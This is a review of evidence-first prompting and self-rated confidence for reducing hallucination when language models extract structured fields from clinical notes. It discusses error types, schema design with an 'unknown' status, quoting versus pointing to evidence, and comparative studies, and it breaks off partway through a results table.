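# Evidence-first prompting and self-rated confidence as ways to reduce hallucination in clinical language model outputs

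## The two prompts and the reasons given for them

Clinical extraction turns clinical text into defined items, such as whether a patient has a diagnosis, with its date or severity. Disease registries, trials and hospital audits need these items in a table, but doctors record many of them only in prose, such as discharge summaries, pathology reports and clinic letters. Large language models, which write text one word or word fragment at a time, can extract these items by following written instructions, called the prompt. Whoever builds the system lists the items to fill in for each document, called fields, and the model returns a value or label for each one, called a judgement.

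Sometimes that judgement has no basis in the document. Hallucination here means output that the source text does not support, even if it is true. People often recommend two additions to the prompt to reduce it. An evidence-first prompt makes the model give supporting text from the source before its judgement. A request for self-rated confidence makes the model write a number or word for how likely its judgement is to be right. There are several separate reasons for this advice, and some could be false even if the others are true.

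### What counts as an error

A short invented note will serve as the running example:

> 58-year-old woman with three days of breathlessness and dry cough. Denies chest pain. Mother has type 2 diabetes. Pulmonary embolism suspected on arrival; CT angiogram showed no embolism and a right lower lobe pneumonia. Started amoxicillin. Home tomorrow, GP review in one week.

Suppose a registry has four fields for the patient: chest pain, diabetes, pulmonary embolism (a clot in the arteries of the lung) and current smoking. Each can be "yes", "no" or "not documented". Chest pain should be "no", and so should pulmonary embolism, because the scan ruled it out. Diabetes should be "not documented" because the note mentions only her mother's, and smoking should be "not documented" because the note never mentions it.

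A model can go wrong on such a note in four ways. It can fabricate a detail, such as a smoking history. It can draw an inference that the text does not support, such as "not a smoker" because a doctor would have mentioned it. It can get a stated detail wrong, such as by placing the pneumonia in the left lung. Or it can omit the pneumonia. Human experts found the same kinds of error for *Dementia-R1* (2026), a project on predicting the course of dementia from clinical notes. They checked the cognitive and dementia scores that a small open model had extracted from 600 notes and found 11 errors. In three, the model had supplied a score although the note contained only the name of the test. In four, it had missed a score, and in others it had assigned a real score to the wrong visit.

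A "no" in the smoking field might well be true of this patient, but it would still be a hallucination by the definition above. Models have real trouble telling an explicit denial from silence. In *Measuring the sensitivity of LLM-based structured extraction*, Murin (2026) ran three differently worded prompts, one of them evidence-first, over hospital discharge summaries with OpenAI's GPT-5.4 models. Murin then compared the answers on 17 yes/no/not-documented fields. When two prompts disagreed, the answers were "yes" and "no" in only 1.9% of cases and "no" and "not documented" in 68.6%. The study had no human answer key, so the results show which judgements were unstable but not which prompt was right.

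Researchers do not agree on where inference ends and fabrication begins. *Impact of Detailed Versus Generic Instructions on Fine-Tuned Language Models* defines hallucination as any clinical information that is neither present in the reference text nor entailed by it. This definition depends heavily on what counts as "entailed". In the invented note, the team treats the pneumonia with amoxicillin, which acts on bacteria and not on viruses. A doctor would infer that the team suspected a bacterial cause, although the note never uses the word "bacterial".

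Augnito Research (2026), part of a clinical-documentation company, measured the disagreement in *Beyond Literal Summarization*. It had one model write visit notes from 100 doctor-patient conversations and a second model judge every claim in those notes. When told to flag anything the conversation did not explicitly contain, the judge found a mean hallucination rate of 35.2%. When told to accept paraphrases, equivalent drug names and medically reasonable inferences, and given a medical terminology database to consult, it found a rate of 9.1%. Human annotators found 10.4%.

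Some of the literal judge's objections were plainly silly: it rejected "lisinopril" because the patient had used the trade name, Zestril. Others are harder to dismiss. The doctor in the printed example never names peptic ulcer disease, but the lenient judge accepted it as a diagnosis because the patient had burning stomach pain and had taken ibuprofen for months, and the doctor ordered a test for the bacterium that causes ulcers. That is a sensible working diagnosis in a visit note, but entering "peptic ulcer: yes" in a registry would be premature, since the doctor was still testing. The sample note also gives the patient's age as 54 and his smoking history as 15 pack-years (a pack-year is a pack a day for a year). The printed conversation doesn't include his age, and he said only that he had smoked for about fifteen years, not how much. The paper doesn't include either item among its examples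 of hallucination. The close averages, 9.1% and 10.4%, do not show that the judge and the humans objected to the same claims.

Before anyone counts extraction errors, someone has to decide how much inference to allow for each field. A broader definition of hallucination would not help with this decision. Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2025), in *Medical Hallucination in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare*, use the term for any misleading medical content, including both false claims about medicine and misreadings of a document. *Fostering effective hybrid human-LLM reasoning and decision making* distinguishes factuality hallucinations, which contradict the real world, from faithfulness hallucinations, which depart from the instructions or the supplied text. Extraction requires faithfulness to the note, and quoting the note can help only with that.

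### How often models get it wrong

*MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a reporting checklist for studies of medical summarisation, gives published hallucination rates ranging from 1.47% to 61.6%. Part of that range comes from whether studies count sentences or whole documents. The low figure comes from Asgari, Pimenta and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*. *Serialisation Strategy Matters* (2026) describes their work as the largest manual evaluation of model-written clinical notes to date, with 12,999 annotated sentences, a hallucination rate of 1.47% and an omission rate of 3.45%. Kornblith and colleagues (2025) counted whole documents. They had GPT-4, now an old model, summarise 100 emergency visits, and found hallucinations in 42% of the summaries and clinically relevant omissions in 47%. The two hallucination rates are closer than they look, because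 if 1.47% of sentences contain a hallucination and the errors fall independently, about 36% of thirty-sentence documents will contain at least one.

Those are free-text tasks. In extraction, where the model fills in fields, omissions tend to outnumber inventions. *Medical Feature Extraction From Clinical Examination Notes* tested a model on a private set of 26,297 features. Depending on the feature, up to 7% of the findings the model reported were not in the notes, and it missed up to 23% of those that were. The gap is wider in extraction from trial papers for meta-analysis. *What level of automation is "good enough"?* reports that 87.8% of all errors were missing fields and 10.3% were incorrect values. A prompt that makes a model more cautious therefore addresses the less common type of error and could increase omissions.

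The problem persists with newer models, at least where the field calls for an assessment. *Retrieve-Then-Verify for Evaluating Evidence Support and Hallucination* had models rate the risk of bias in published trials, then searched the papers for text supporting each rating. About 35% of judgements by GPT-5, the best of the models, had no such support, though many of these matched the human judgements. Passages missed by the search would inflate that figure, so it is better read as an upper estimate.

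The reference data used to score a model can also be wrong. In *Leveraging large language models to populate structured clinical case report forms*, a radiation oncology study, a model's values matched the hospital's routine data 83.8% of the time on the test set. Manual review then found that about 7.5% of the routine data were inaccurate.

### Three prompts for one note

A plain prompt for the invented note might read:

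> Read the note. For each field, answer yes, no or not documented. Fields: chest pain, diabetes, pulmonary embolism, current smoker.

An evidence-first version adds a step before the answer:

> Read the note. For each field, first copy word for word the passage that bears on it, or write "none found". Then, using only that passage, answer yes, no or not documented.

A third version keeps all of this and adds one more line:

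> Last, give a number from 0 to 100 for how likely your answer is to be right.

The outputs below are invented too, though each is of a kind that models produce.

| Field (right judgement) | Plain prompt | Evidence-first prompt | Confidence, if requested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest pain (no) | no | "Denies chest pain": no | 98 |
| Diabetes (not documented) | yes | "Mother has type 2 diabetes": not documented | 90 |
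| Pulmonary embolism (no) | yes | "Pulmonary embolism suspected on arrival": yes | 70 |
| Current smoker (not documented) | no | none found: not documented | 95 |

In this made-up case, the quotes correct two fields. Copying out the word "Mother" makes it hard to then record the patient as diabetic, and finding nothing to copy about smoking leads to "not documented". The embolism field is still wrong because the quote, though genuine, stops before the half of the sentence that reverses its meaning. Its confidence of 70 is the lowest of the four, so a reviewer who checked only the least certain field would catch the mistake. Each of these steps is a separate claim that needs to be tested on real outputs.

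### Why a quote might help

Verbatim quotes entered the field as something to train a model to do. Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022), in *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, trained a 280-billion-parameter DeepMind model, GopherCite, to answer questions with an exact passage from a web page or a supplied document. Human raters found its answers both plausible and supported 80% of the time on one set of factual questions. GopherCite wrote the answer first and the quote second. With *c* standing for the source documents, the paper expresses this as:

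P(answer, evidence | question, *c*) = P(answer | question, *c*) × P(evidence | answer, question, *c*)

The first factor on the right does not contain the evidence, so the quote cannot influence the answer. It is a justification found afterwards, and Menick and colleagues made no attempt to guarantee that it reflected the model's reason for answering as it did. An evidence-first prompt reverses the order:

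P(evidence, answer | question, *c*) = P(evidence | question, *c*) × P(answer | evidence, question, *c*)

Here the judgement depends on the quote as well as the document. According to the steering claim, a relevant passage placed just before the judgement should pull it towards what the passage supports, because a language model writes each word based on the words before it. A badly chosen passage should likewise pull the judgement the wrong way, as with the embolism.

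The method in *Attribute First, then Generate* (Slobodkin, Hirsch and colleagues, 2024) follows this order. It first selects spans of the source, discards any that string-matching cannot find there, groups the rest into a plan, and then writes one sentence per group. On long-form question answering, an automatic test found 79% to 89% of sentences supported by their citations, depending on the variant, against 50% for a baseline that wrote text and citations together. On summarising several documents, the baseline did better, with 89% against 73% to 80%, but it cited roughly ten times as much text per sentence, which makes support easier to find.

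Vendors began recommending the idea to their users. Anthropic's *Prompt engineering for Claude's long context window* (2023) describes a test with multiple-choice questions about government documents of 70,000 tokens or more (a token is a word or part of one). Extracting relevant quotes before answering helped the small model, Claude Instant 1.2, in every head-to-head comparison, though combining quotes with worked examples could hurt performance when the answer was at the very end of the document. The larger Claude 2 improved from 0.939 to 0.961 with both quotes and examples, so the gain can't be attributed to quotes alone. That December, the developer Willison (2023) relayed that Anthropic had raised Claude 2.1's score on one of its evaluations from 27% to 98% by making the reply open with a phrase announcing the most relevant sentence. Recent Claude models reject requests that pre-write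 the start of a reply, so this method no longer works in that form.

Anthropic still recommends extracting quotes first. Its *Prompting best practices*, which covers the company's current models, gives the example of a prompt for a physician's assistant that collects quotes from patient records before listing anything of diagnostic use. But the guidance is for long documents, which Anthropic's *Reduce hallucinations* puts at more than 20,000 tokens, and the stated benefit is that quoting helps the model concentrate on the relevant part and ignore the rest. A fifty-word note contains little irrelevant text. Anyone filling in fields from short notes is relying on the steering claim in a setting where the vendors do not make it.

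One could test steering by running the same model over the same notes with the quote before the judgement, after it, and absent. If steering occurs, quoting first should give more accurate judgements than quoting after. If the two are equally accurate and both beat the plain prompt, the order doesn't matter. A sharper test replaces the model's quote with a different passage before the model writes its judgement, then checks whether the judgement changes. Both tests are harder to interpret on newer models. Anthropic's latest models always have a private reasoning stage enabled, which often precedes the visible reply, so the model may have reached a judgement before it starts writing the quote.

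A second claim is that quotes make errors checkable. OpenAI gives this reason for citations in its developer guide, saying that they help readers verify a response. The claim could hold even if quoting did not improve the judgement, and it applies whether the quote is written before or after the judgement, since both are equally easy to look up. Code can test whether the quoted words occur in the source, and a person or second model can test whether they justify the judgement. The claim would be supported if reviewers with quotes caught more of the errors than reviewers without them, or caught as many in less time. Slobodkin and colleagues report that, outside medicine, their short citations cut the effort of fact-checking by more than half compared with longer citations.

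The third claim is that requiring a quote gives the model an occasion to abstain, by answering "unknown" or declining to answer, when it finds nothing to quote. Anthropic told users in an earlier guide, *Long context window tips*, to have the model answer only if it found relevant quotes, and the sample prompts in its current guide include a phrase for the model to use when it finds none. Menick and colleagues also had their system abstain, and its score rose from 80% to 90% when it declined fewer than a third of the questions. But a separately trained scoring model selected which questions to decline, so the result is not evidence that asking for a quote produces abstention.

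Testing this claim requires fields where the correct answer is known to be "not documented", like smoking in the invented note. An evidence-first prompt should increase the share of these fields that the model leaves unanswered. The experiment also has to count documented items that the model now fails to report, because a prompt that yields "none found" everywhere would score perfectly on the undocumented fields. It should also include a plain prompt with an equally explicit "not documented" option. Anthropic recommends permission to say "I don't know" as a separate technique, and without that comparison, an improvement caused by the permission may be attributed to the quote.

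### Why a confidence rating might help

The confidence pattern comes from separate research. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, had Anthropic models of up to 52 billion parameters propose an answer and then assess whether it was true. The probability the models assigned to "true" separated right answers from wrong ones across trivia, arithmetic, code and other tasks, and the separation was better in larger models. However, the models overestimated how plausible their own answers were, and the probabilities matched actual accuracy well only when the prompt contained worked examples. The researchers also trained models to estimate how likely they were to be able to answer a question at all. This estimate rose when the prompt contained relevant source material, which is roughly what one would want in extraction.

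The researchers read these probabilities out of the model, whereas self-rated confidence is a number the model writes as text. *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words* (2022) trained a model to follow each arithmetic answer with a line such as "Confidence: 19%". A clinical prompt can ask for a number in the same format, but it doesn't give the model that training.

The usual claim for the pattern is that wrong judgements should get low confidence ratings, so a person can review those and skip the rest. Testing this requires judgements with known right answers, to measure discrimination (how well confidence ranks right judgements above wrong ones) and calibration (whether judgements rated at 90 are right 90% of the time). *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) gives some reason to expect the ratings to help identify errors. It examined a model's internal states and found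 that the position just before the answer, where the answer takes shape, had no causal role in the confidence the model later stated. The position just after the answer held richer information. This suggests that the rating is a fresh evaluation of how well the answer fits the question. Such an evaluation could catch a slip, but it could equally repeat a misreading, since the same model makes it.

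A more ambitious claim is that having to give a rating makes the model more careful. The best support comes from Jang, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Confidence Triggers Self-Verification*. They trained two small models only on confidence labels, which were based on how often the model got each grade-school maths problem right in ten attempts. After training, 20% of the Llama model's answers contained explicit self-checking, up from under 1.5%, and its accuracy on that type of problem rose from 68.7% to 71.3%. Most of that gain vanished when the labels were random. When the request for confidence came before the reasoning instead of after the answer, accuracy fell below that of the untrained model.

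All of this came from training, and writing a prompt does not change a model's weights. A confidence rating given last also cannot alter the judgement before it, because the model writes its answer in order, which is also the reason for asking it to quote evidence first. Asking for a rating could still affect the judgement, because the model processes the whole prompt before it writes anything and may reason differently when the prompt asks for a rating. A simple test would be to run the evidence-first prompt on the same notes with and without its final line, and compare the judgements while ignoring the ratings.

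## Designing the evidence fields

The evidence-first prompt for the invented note asks for a passage and then an answer, both in free text. A system that reads thousands of notes needs them in fixed slots so that code can check them. For each field, the model should return a quote, the quote's location, a status (present, absent or unknown, matching the earlier "yes", "no" and "not documented") and, where the field has one, a value with its unit. With the six sentences of the note numbered in order, correct output would look like this:

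| Field | Quote | Sentence | Status | Value and unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breathlessness | "three days of breathlessness" | 1 | present | 3 days |
| Chest pain | "Denies chest pain" | 2 | absent | |
| Pulmonary embolism | "CT angiogram showed no embolism" | 4 | absent | |
| Diabetes | none | none | unknown | |
| Current smoker | none | none | unknown | |

### What goes in each slot

*CONTEXT-PCa* (Huang, Yi and colleagues, 2026) publishes a schema of this kind and its prompt, for a planned study at University College London Hospitals that will combine prostate MRI scans with facts from reports and clinic letters. Every field in the schema accepts a value or null (meaning no value) and is paired with another field that holds the supporting quote.

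Much of the schema consists of rules about how much the model may infer. Diabetes counts only if a doctor recorded the diagnosis, and the model may not infer it from glucose-lowering drugs. Emphysema counts as chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), but asthma does not. If a letter describes a patient's drinking without giving a quantity, the alcohol field stays null.

The model should record values as they appear in the note and leave any conversion to code. When a pathology report gives a Gleason score (a grade for prostate tumours) but not the newer grade group, Huang and colleagues have the model leave the grade group null, and code calculates it. A model that converts values itself may make arithmetic slips, and even a correct conversion stops code from matching the value to the quote. For example, if the note gives creatinine as 1.3 mg/dL and the model returns 115 µmol/L, the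 returned number appears nowhere in the note.

The quote should be short, because someone may have to read it, but a very short quote can lose its meaning. In Huang and colleagues' worked example, the evidence for diabetes is "type 2 diabetes", from a letter about a man who has it. The same words describe the patient's mother in the invented note, so a search for them would succeed in both documents. A better instruction might ask for the shortest passage that still shows whom the finding concerns, whether it is negated and when it applied.

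The order of the value and its quote also matters. Huang and colleagues put each value before its quote, so the model finds the quote afterwards to justify the value, as in GopherCite. Putting the quote first takes no extra effort, and the quote could then at least influence the value.

Models handle the location field worst. Semin, Dušek and Kasner (2026) explain in *Strategies for Span Labeling with Large Language Models* that a model has no direct access to character positions, so the start and end positions it reports for a quote are informed guesses. Code can find the position by searching for the quoted words, unless they occur more than once. For example, the same blood pressure may appear in both the admission and discharge paragraphs of a summary, and the registry may want only one of those readings. A sentence number identifies which one the model quoted.

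### Why "unknown" needs its own answer

Software that forces a model's output into a schema usually makes the model fill every required field. If the smoking field requires a quote and a "yes" or "no", the model has to produce both, even for a note that never mentions smoking. The schema therefore has to accept an empty quote, and the prompt has to make clear that an empty quote is a correct answer. Huang and colleagues write, "If you cannot quote it, return null."

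The worked example also includes a failure. The illustrative letter does not mention COPD, but the model marks it as true and supplies the quote "long-standing COPD". Code searches the letter, fails to find the quote, replaces the value with null and flags the case. A null can therefore mean either that the letter did not mention COPD or that the model's answer failed the check. Anyone who later counts how often letters omit COPD needs the flag to tell these apart. The study is still a protocol, so it has no results on how often such failures occur.

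Merging "absent" and "unknown" causes problems when code uses the answer, even though for many purposes a finding that nobody mentioned is probably absent. *Unknown is not normal* (Vera Zúñiga, 2026) measured the effect on six clinical calculators. One is the HEART score, which sorts emergency patients with chest pain by risk. It gives 0 to 2 points each for history, ECG (a heart tracing), age, risk factors and troponin (a blood marker of heart damage). A total of 0 to 3 is low risk, 4 to 6 moderate, and 7 or more high.

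Vera Zúñiga's system splits the work between a model and ordinary code. The model reads the note and returns, for each input, a status, a value, a unit, the shortest exact supporting quote and a confidence. Code rejects any claim whose quote is not an exact match for some stretch of the note, and that input becomes unknown. It also converts units and discards implausible values. Then it works out which scores are still possible. If the documented inputs add up to *d* points, and each unknown input *i* can add between *lᵢ* and *uᵢ* points, then:

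*d* + Σ*lᵢ* ≤ score ≤ *d* + Σ*uᵢ*

If the documented inputs total 2 points and the note gives no troponin, the score could be 2, 3 or 4, because troponin adds 0, 1 or 2 points. Scores of 2 and 3 are low risk but 4 is moderate, so the category depends on the missing result and the system prompts the clinician for it. The system does not prompt when the documented points total 0, because the possible scores of 0 to 2 are all low risk, or when they total 4, because the possible scores of 4 to 6 are all moderate. A system that treats a missing troponin as normal would give the first patient 2 points and report low risk, even if the troponin later came back at more than three times the normal limit.

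Vera Zúñiga ran the comparison on 1,200 synthetic emergency cases. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote the notes from fact sheets that omitted each input with probability 0.3, and a simulated clinician answered the system's questions using the hidden true values. With Claude Haiku 4.5 reading the notes, the system reached the right category in 99.4% of cases and asked 0.92 questions per case. Asking about every missing input gave the same accuracy but took 1.78 questions per case. When the same system treated missing inputs as normal, accuracy fell to 91.2%, and it under-triaged 8.5% of patients, placing them in a lower-risk category than the true one.

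These figures describe decisions made after questioning, not extraction alone, and they depend on how much the notes omit. Vera Zúñiga chose the cases so that half of the notes left the category open. A further simulation assumed perfect extraction and did not select cases this way. In that simulation, treating missing inputs as normal gave 96.4% accuracy when notes omitted 10% of inputs, 89.9% at 30% and 82.4% at 50%.

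The kind of extraction error mattered more than the number of errors. Qwen3.5-9B, a model small enough to run on a laptop, missed 17% of the findings that the notes explicitly denied. But it labelled them unknown, so the system asked about them and still got 99.8% of cases right. About once in 45 cases, Haiku wrote "absent" for a finding the note never mentioned, and this caused most of its small loss of accuracy.

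Overall accuracy can hide the harm of assuming that missing findings are normal. In another run, the simulated clinician sometimes could not answer or answered wrongly. The system that asked questions scored 87.0% and the one that assumed normality scored 88.0%, because Vera Zúñiga counted abstentions as errors and the questioning system abstained more often. Under-triage was still 0.3% for the questioning system and 8.4% for the other. When a registry is built from old notes, there is nobody to ask, so many fields will have to stay unknown.

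Of the 584 published case reports that Vera Zúñiga took from MedCalc-Bench, a benchmark for medical calculations, only 52% contained enough information to settle the category. The figure was 13% for HEART and 90% for PERC, a rule for excluding pulmonary embolism. Treating missing inputs as normal gave the benchmark's category for 69% of the reports. This last figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because the benchmark also treats unmentioned inputs as absent or normal. Much of the shortfall probably comes from the model and the benchmark's annotators reading the reports differently. The code can also compute the wrong range of possible answers if the statuses it receives are wrong. For 7% of the reports, the benchmark's answer fell outside that range, which Vera Zúñiga attributes to extraction errors.

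The study also compared Haiku's self-rated confidence with its actual accuracy. The two differed by 1.4 percentage points on average, and by 0.2 points after Vera Zúñiga adjusted the ratings using a separate 30% of the cases. Qwen's confidence came from the probabilities of its output words instead of a self-rating, and its gap before adjustment was 4.8 points. A small gap is not very informative here, because a model that is nearly always right can achieve it by rating everything near 100%.

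In a more practical test, the clinician had to confirm any value that could change the decision and had an adjusted confidence below 0.9. With Haiku, this took about 18 confirmations across the 1,200 cases and caught 9 errors. That is a high yield, but accuracy rose only from 99.4% to 99.7%, which was not significant. Raising the threshold to 0.99 took about 990 confirmations and caught 19 errors. The ten additional errors had ratings of 0.95 or more.

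The absolute accuracies are probably higher than the systems would achieve in real work. The synthetic notes state each documented value exactly, and a Claude model wrote the notes that another Claude model read. A small comparison with notes written by Qwen suggested that using Claude for both raised accuracy by about 3 percentage points. The clinician is simulated in software, and one physician, Vera Zúñiga, reviewed how the calculators interpret their inputs. Zúñiga expects the differences in safety between the systems to carry over to real work better than the accuracies. This seems right, since filling gaps with zeros leads almost automatically to under-triage.

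### Copying the text or pointing to it

The model can copy the evidence word for word, or it can give a line or sentence number and have code copy the text.

Semin and colleagues report that models tend to "fix" text as they copy it, by correcting typos, changing capitals or even correcting facts. Clinical notes are full of typos and odd abbreviations, so a model can make a correct judgement but support it with a quote that fails an exact match. The rules of Vera Zúñiga and of Huang and colleagues would discard that judgement. Ignoring differences in case and spacing recovers some of these judgements, but looser matching introduces its own errors. Semin and colleagues also propose restricting the model at each step to words that continue some passage of the input. This makes invented quotes impossible, but the builder has to run the model locally, because the method alters the probabilities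 from which the model picks each word.

Pointing gives the same guarantee with any model. *SafeLLM* (Ive, Jozsa and colleagues, 2026) compared it with copying, using clinical guidelines instead of patient notes. To point, the model answered each question with line numbers from a guideline that code had numbered, and code then retrieved those lines. On 96 questions about short hospital guidelines, the open model GPT-OSS-120B recovered 94% of the words in the reference answers by pointing and 83% by copying. But its answers averaged 109 words when it pointed and 45 when it copied, compared with 39 for the reference answers.

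Pointing's extra recall may come entirely from a difference in the prompts' instructions. The pointing prompt asks for "the MAXIMUM number" of relevant lines and tells the model to include a line when unsure, while the copying prompt asks for the minimum that answers the question. Ive and colleagues also built the reference answers for the short guidelines by selecting lines from them, which favours a method that returns lines. On 50 questions about longer cancer guidelines, for which clinicians wrote the reference answers freely, recall was 57% for pointing and 53% for copying, a difference that was not significant. On 500 questions about national guidelines, GPT-5-mini's answers averaged 441 words with 94% recall when it pointed, and 69 words with 89% recall when it copied.

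Clinicians then rated the answers to the 96 hospital questions. None of the line-number answers had major omissions and 8% had minor ones, but 29% contained material that the question did not call for. Major omissions appeared in 17% of the answers from another prompt, which asked for the smallest safe set of copied sentences. The clinicians did not rate answers from the plain copying prompt, so this result is better evidence about asking for as little as possible than about copying. A builder who asks for the "shortest quote" should expect some of the same omissions, particularly in fields that depend on several passages.

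Pointing to lines rules out invented text, but the model can still choose the wrong lines or too few of them. ArchEHR-QA, a yearly competition, tests this on patient records. Teams build systems that answer patients' questions about a hospital stay, and human annotators mark which numbered sentences of the notes each answer needs. Irankhah and Fodeh (2026), in *Yale-DM-Lab at ArchEHR-QA 2026*, had several models list the sentence numbers and used code to delete any number that did not exist in the note. On the 20 development cases, when they kept only the sentences that a majority of runs chose, they found 42% of the needed sentences, and 73% of the sentences they kept were needed. When they kept every sentence that any run chose, they found 64% of the needed sentences, and 65% of those they kept were needed.

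Kovács, Schmitt and Recski (2025), in *KR Labs at ArchEHR-QA 2025*, extended the idea to whole answers. Their system selects the relevant sentences, then a model writes an answer template with gaps, and code fills the gaps with the selected sentences word for word. The system scored 42.0% overall, compared with 30.7% for the organisers' baseline, which used a larger model. It found 57% of the essential sentences, compared with 22% for the baseline, but only 48% of the sentences it cited were essential, compared with 72% for the baseline.

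Selected sentences go into the template unchanged, but the model still writes the words around them. Kovács and colleagues print one answer in which an emergency repair of the aorta "was performed due to:" three sentences listed from the note. All three are genuine, but the last reports that the wound is healing well, so a later finding is presented as a reason for the operation. A field name can also mislead, as when "Diabetes: present" appears beside a genuine sentence about the patient's mother. The competition also limited answers to 75 words, and when an answer ran over, a model rewrote it, so the quoted sentences were no longer guaranteed to match the note word for word.

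Evidence fields that cite whole sentences can keep context that short quotes cut off. If the model cites all of sentence 4 of the invented note instead of quoting only its first half, the reviewer also sees the scan result that rules out the embolism. However, the reviewer has more text to read, and the field can still omit a denial in the next sentence.

A system can also combine the methods. *Unlocking Criminal Court Decisions* (2026) describes a pipeline for court judgments in which the model copies the evidence, code finds that text in the judgment and wraps it in a numbered tag, and later steps refer to the number. A clinical system could do the same and show the reviewer the whole sentence around the quote.

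### How much the schema and the wording change the answers

Murin's comparison of three prompts gives some idea of how much these choices matter. When Murin merged "no" and "not documented", the two answers behind most of the disagreement, Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance (0 is chance, 1 is perfect), rose from 0.69 to 0.81 for the small version of GPT-5.4 and from 0.68 to 0.91 for the full one.

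Murin suggests merging "absent" and "unknown" for users who only need to know whether a finding is present, or using a separate field to record whether the note addresses the topic. Merging is still compatible with Vera Zúñiga's advice to keep "unknown" separate throughout if the merged answer means "not shown to be present". But someone may later read it as "absent", which is the mistake that caused the under-triage.

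Some of the instability comes from the prompts rather than the models. All three prompts tell the model not to answer "no" just because a note doesn't mention something. But for a patient with acute delirium and no record of dementia, one prompt's rule for the cognitive impairment field gives "no", while the evidence-first prompt allows either "no" or "not documented". The third prompt, a questionnaire, at first produced answers that differed systematically from those of the other two, so Murin had a model rewrite it. The final version warns against answering "no" in four named fields merely because, for example, the hospital stay looked uncomplicated. On the development notes, the rewriting cut the targeted disagreements from 547 to 75. Specific rules for each field appear to reduce disagreement more than a general instruction about silence does.

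Changing the model affected the answers more than changing the prompt's wording did. Each prompt also asked for the main reason for admission, chosen from a list of 47. Changing the prompt changed this answer on about one note in eight with the full model and on 26% to 32% of notes with the small model. Switching between the two models with the same prompt changed it on nearly half. Agreement between the models was also low on the yes/no/not-documented fields, with a median kappa of 0.32 to 0.43 under the same prompt. Anyone who replaces the model in a working system should therefore repeat the checks, even if the prompt stays the same.

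Murin's evidence-first prompt differs from the one in the invented example. It tells the model to find evidence for each field before assigning a value, but the output has only one free-text evidence slot for the whole note, and the model may paraphrase there. Because Murin also turned off the models' reasoning mode, they had nowhere to write a separate quote before each judgement. The study therefore tests telling a model to look for evidence without requiring it to write out that evidence for each field.

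## Whether demanding evidence improves the judgement

Murin's study had no answer key, so it cannot show whether requiring a quote makes judgements more accurate. Few studies use documents with known answers to compare prompts that differ only in whether they ask for a quote. The one that comes closest uses abstracts of cancer trials instead of patient notes.

### The same task with and without a quote

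Windisch, Weyrich and colleagues (2026), in *Show Your Work*, gave three models the titles and abstracts of 200 randomised cancer trials from 2005 to 2023. The models had to label whether each trial accepted patients with localised disease, metastatic disease (cancer that has spread to distant parts of the body) or both. One prompt asked for the label alone, and the other also asked for a supporting quote copied word for word from the abstract. The models could abstain if the abstract lacked enough information. The researchers ran each prompt three times per abstract, giving 600 runs for each model and prompt.

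| Model | Coverage, label only | Coverage, label and quote | Accuracy of the labels given |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 84.3% | slightly higher with quotes |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 98.3% | 92.8% | slightly higher with quotes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 96.0% | 94.5% | lower with quotes |

Coverage is the share of cases in which the system gives a judgement. It fell for all three models, by about 11 runs for GPT-5.2, 33 for Gemini and 9 for Claude. The models abstained more often, and Gemini also produced some invalid outputs. Since the models could also abstain under the label-only prompt, the extra abstentions seem to come from the quote requirement. This supports the claim that having to quote gives a model an occasion to abstain, though the effect is small.

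The accuracy changes are harder to interpret. Windisch and colleagues measured accuracy with macro-F1, an average over the labels that gives rare labels as much weight as common ones, and they scored only the runs in which the model gave an answer. The score can therefore rise without any single judgement improving, if a model stops labelling the hardest abstracts once it has to quote and only the easier ones are scored. Gemini lost the most coverage and was one of the two models whose score rose. Results also varied somewhat between runs, with agreement across the three repetitions (Fleiss' kappa) ranging from 0.829 to 0.969.

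Code found the quote word for word in the abstract in 83.3% to 91.2% of runs. Most of the remaining runs probably had missing answers rather than altered quotes. GPT-5.2, for example, gave a label in only 84.3% of runs and a valid quote in at least 83.3%, so it can have misquoted the abstract in very few. But when a separate model judged whether each quote supported its label, it accepted only 48.0% to 78.8% of them, depending on which model had supplied the quotes.

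The labels were still mostly right, so either the judge was too strict or the models often relied on more of the abstract than they quoted. An oncologist who reads "adjuvant chemotherapy", which usually means chemotherapy after surgery, will infer that the disease was probably localised, but a strict judge might require the abstract to state this. If the models did rely on more than they quoted, the quotes did little to steer their judgement. The quotes helped more with sorting good judgements from bad ones than with making good ones. When Windisch and colleagues kept only the labels whose quotes the judge had accepted, macro-F1 rose, though coverage fell.

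Nayakanti, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Verdicts Without Annotated Evidence*, found that asking for quotes barely changed accuracy in a task from outside medicine. A model reads a contract and decides whether each of 17 fixed statements follows from it, conflicts with it or is not mentioned. This resembles filling in registry fields, which also need an option for information missing from the document. The test set has 123 contracts, giving 2,091 judgements. Qwen3.5-9B, the small model that Vera Zúñiga also used, got 75.3% right when the prompt asked only for the verdict and 74.7% when it also asked for word-for-word quotes. After further training on verdicts alone, the model got 89.9% right without quotes and 89.6% with them.

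The first of these gaps is about 13 judgements. With the quote prompt, 25 of the untrained model's outputs were too malformed for code to read, and Nayakanti and colleagues counted them as wrong, so the more complicated format could explain the whole gap. The quote prompt also asked for step-by-step reasoning and a confidence score, so a gain from one addition could have cancelled a loss from another. Because the requested output puts the verdict before the quotes, the quotes cannot influence it.

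A better reason to test quotes separately from accuracy is that the model with the most accurate judgements may also be the one whose quotes are hardest to check. Of the models that Nayakanti and colleagues used without further training, GPT-5.2 had the highest accuracy, 80.8%. But on statements that the contract addressed, all its quotes matched the contract word for word in only 48.7% of cases, compared with 77.5% for Gemma-4-31B, an open model with 78.6% accuracy.

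### Where quotes seemed to help

The best evidence that quotes raise accuracy comes from two older models, GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Elbakian and Carton (2025), in *Retrieving Versus Understanding Extractive Evidence in Few-Shot Learning*, tested them on 300 items from each of five datasets in which people had marked the passages that justify the right answer. In HealthFC, the model decides whether a systematic review or trial supports a health claim. In Evidence Inference, it decides which of two treatments did better on some outcome, according to an article. In SciFact it checks scientific claims against abstracts, in MultiRC it answers reading comprehension questions, and in WikiAttack it decides whether a comment on Wikipedia is a personal attack. All the prompts compared below contained worked examples, and the figures are shares of right answers.

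| Dataset | Model | No quote | Judgement, then quote | Quote, then judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthFC | GPT-4 | 0.733 | 0.835 | 0.783 |
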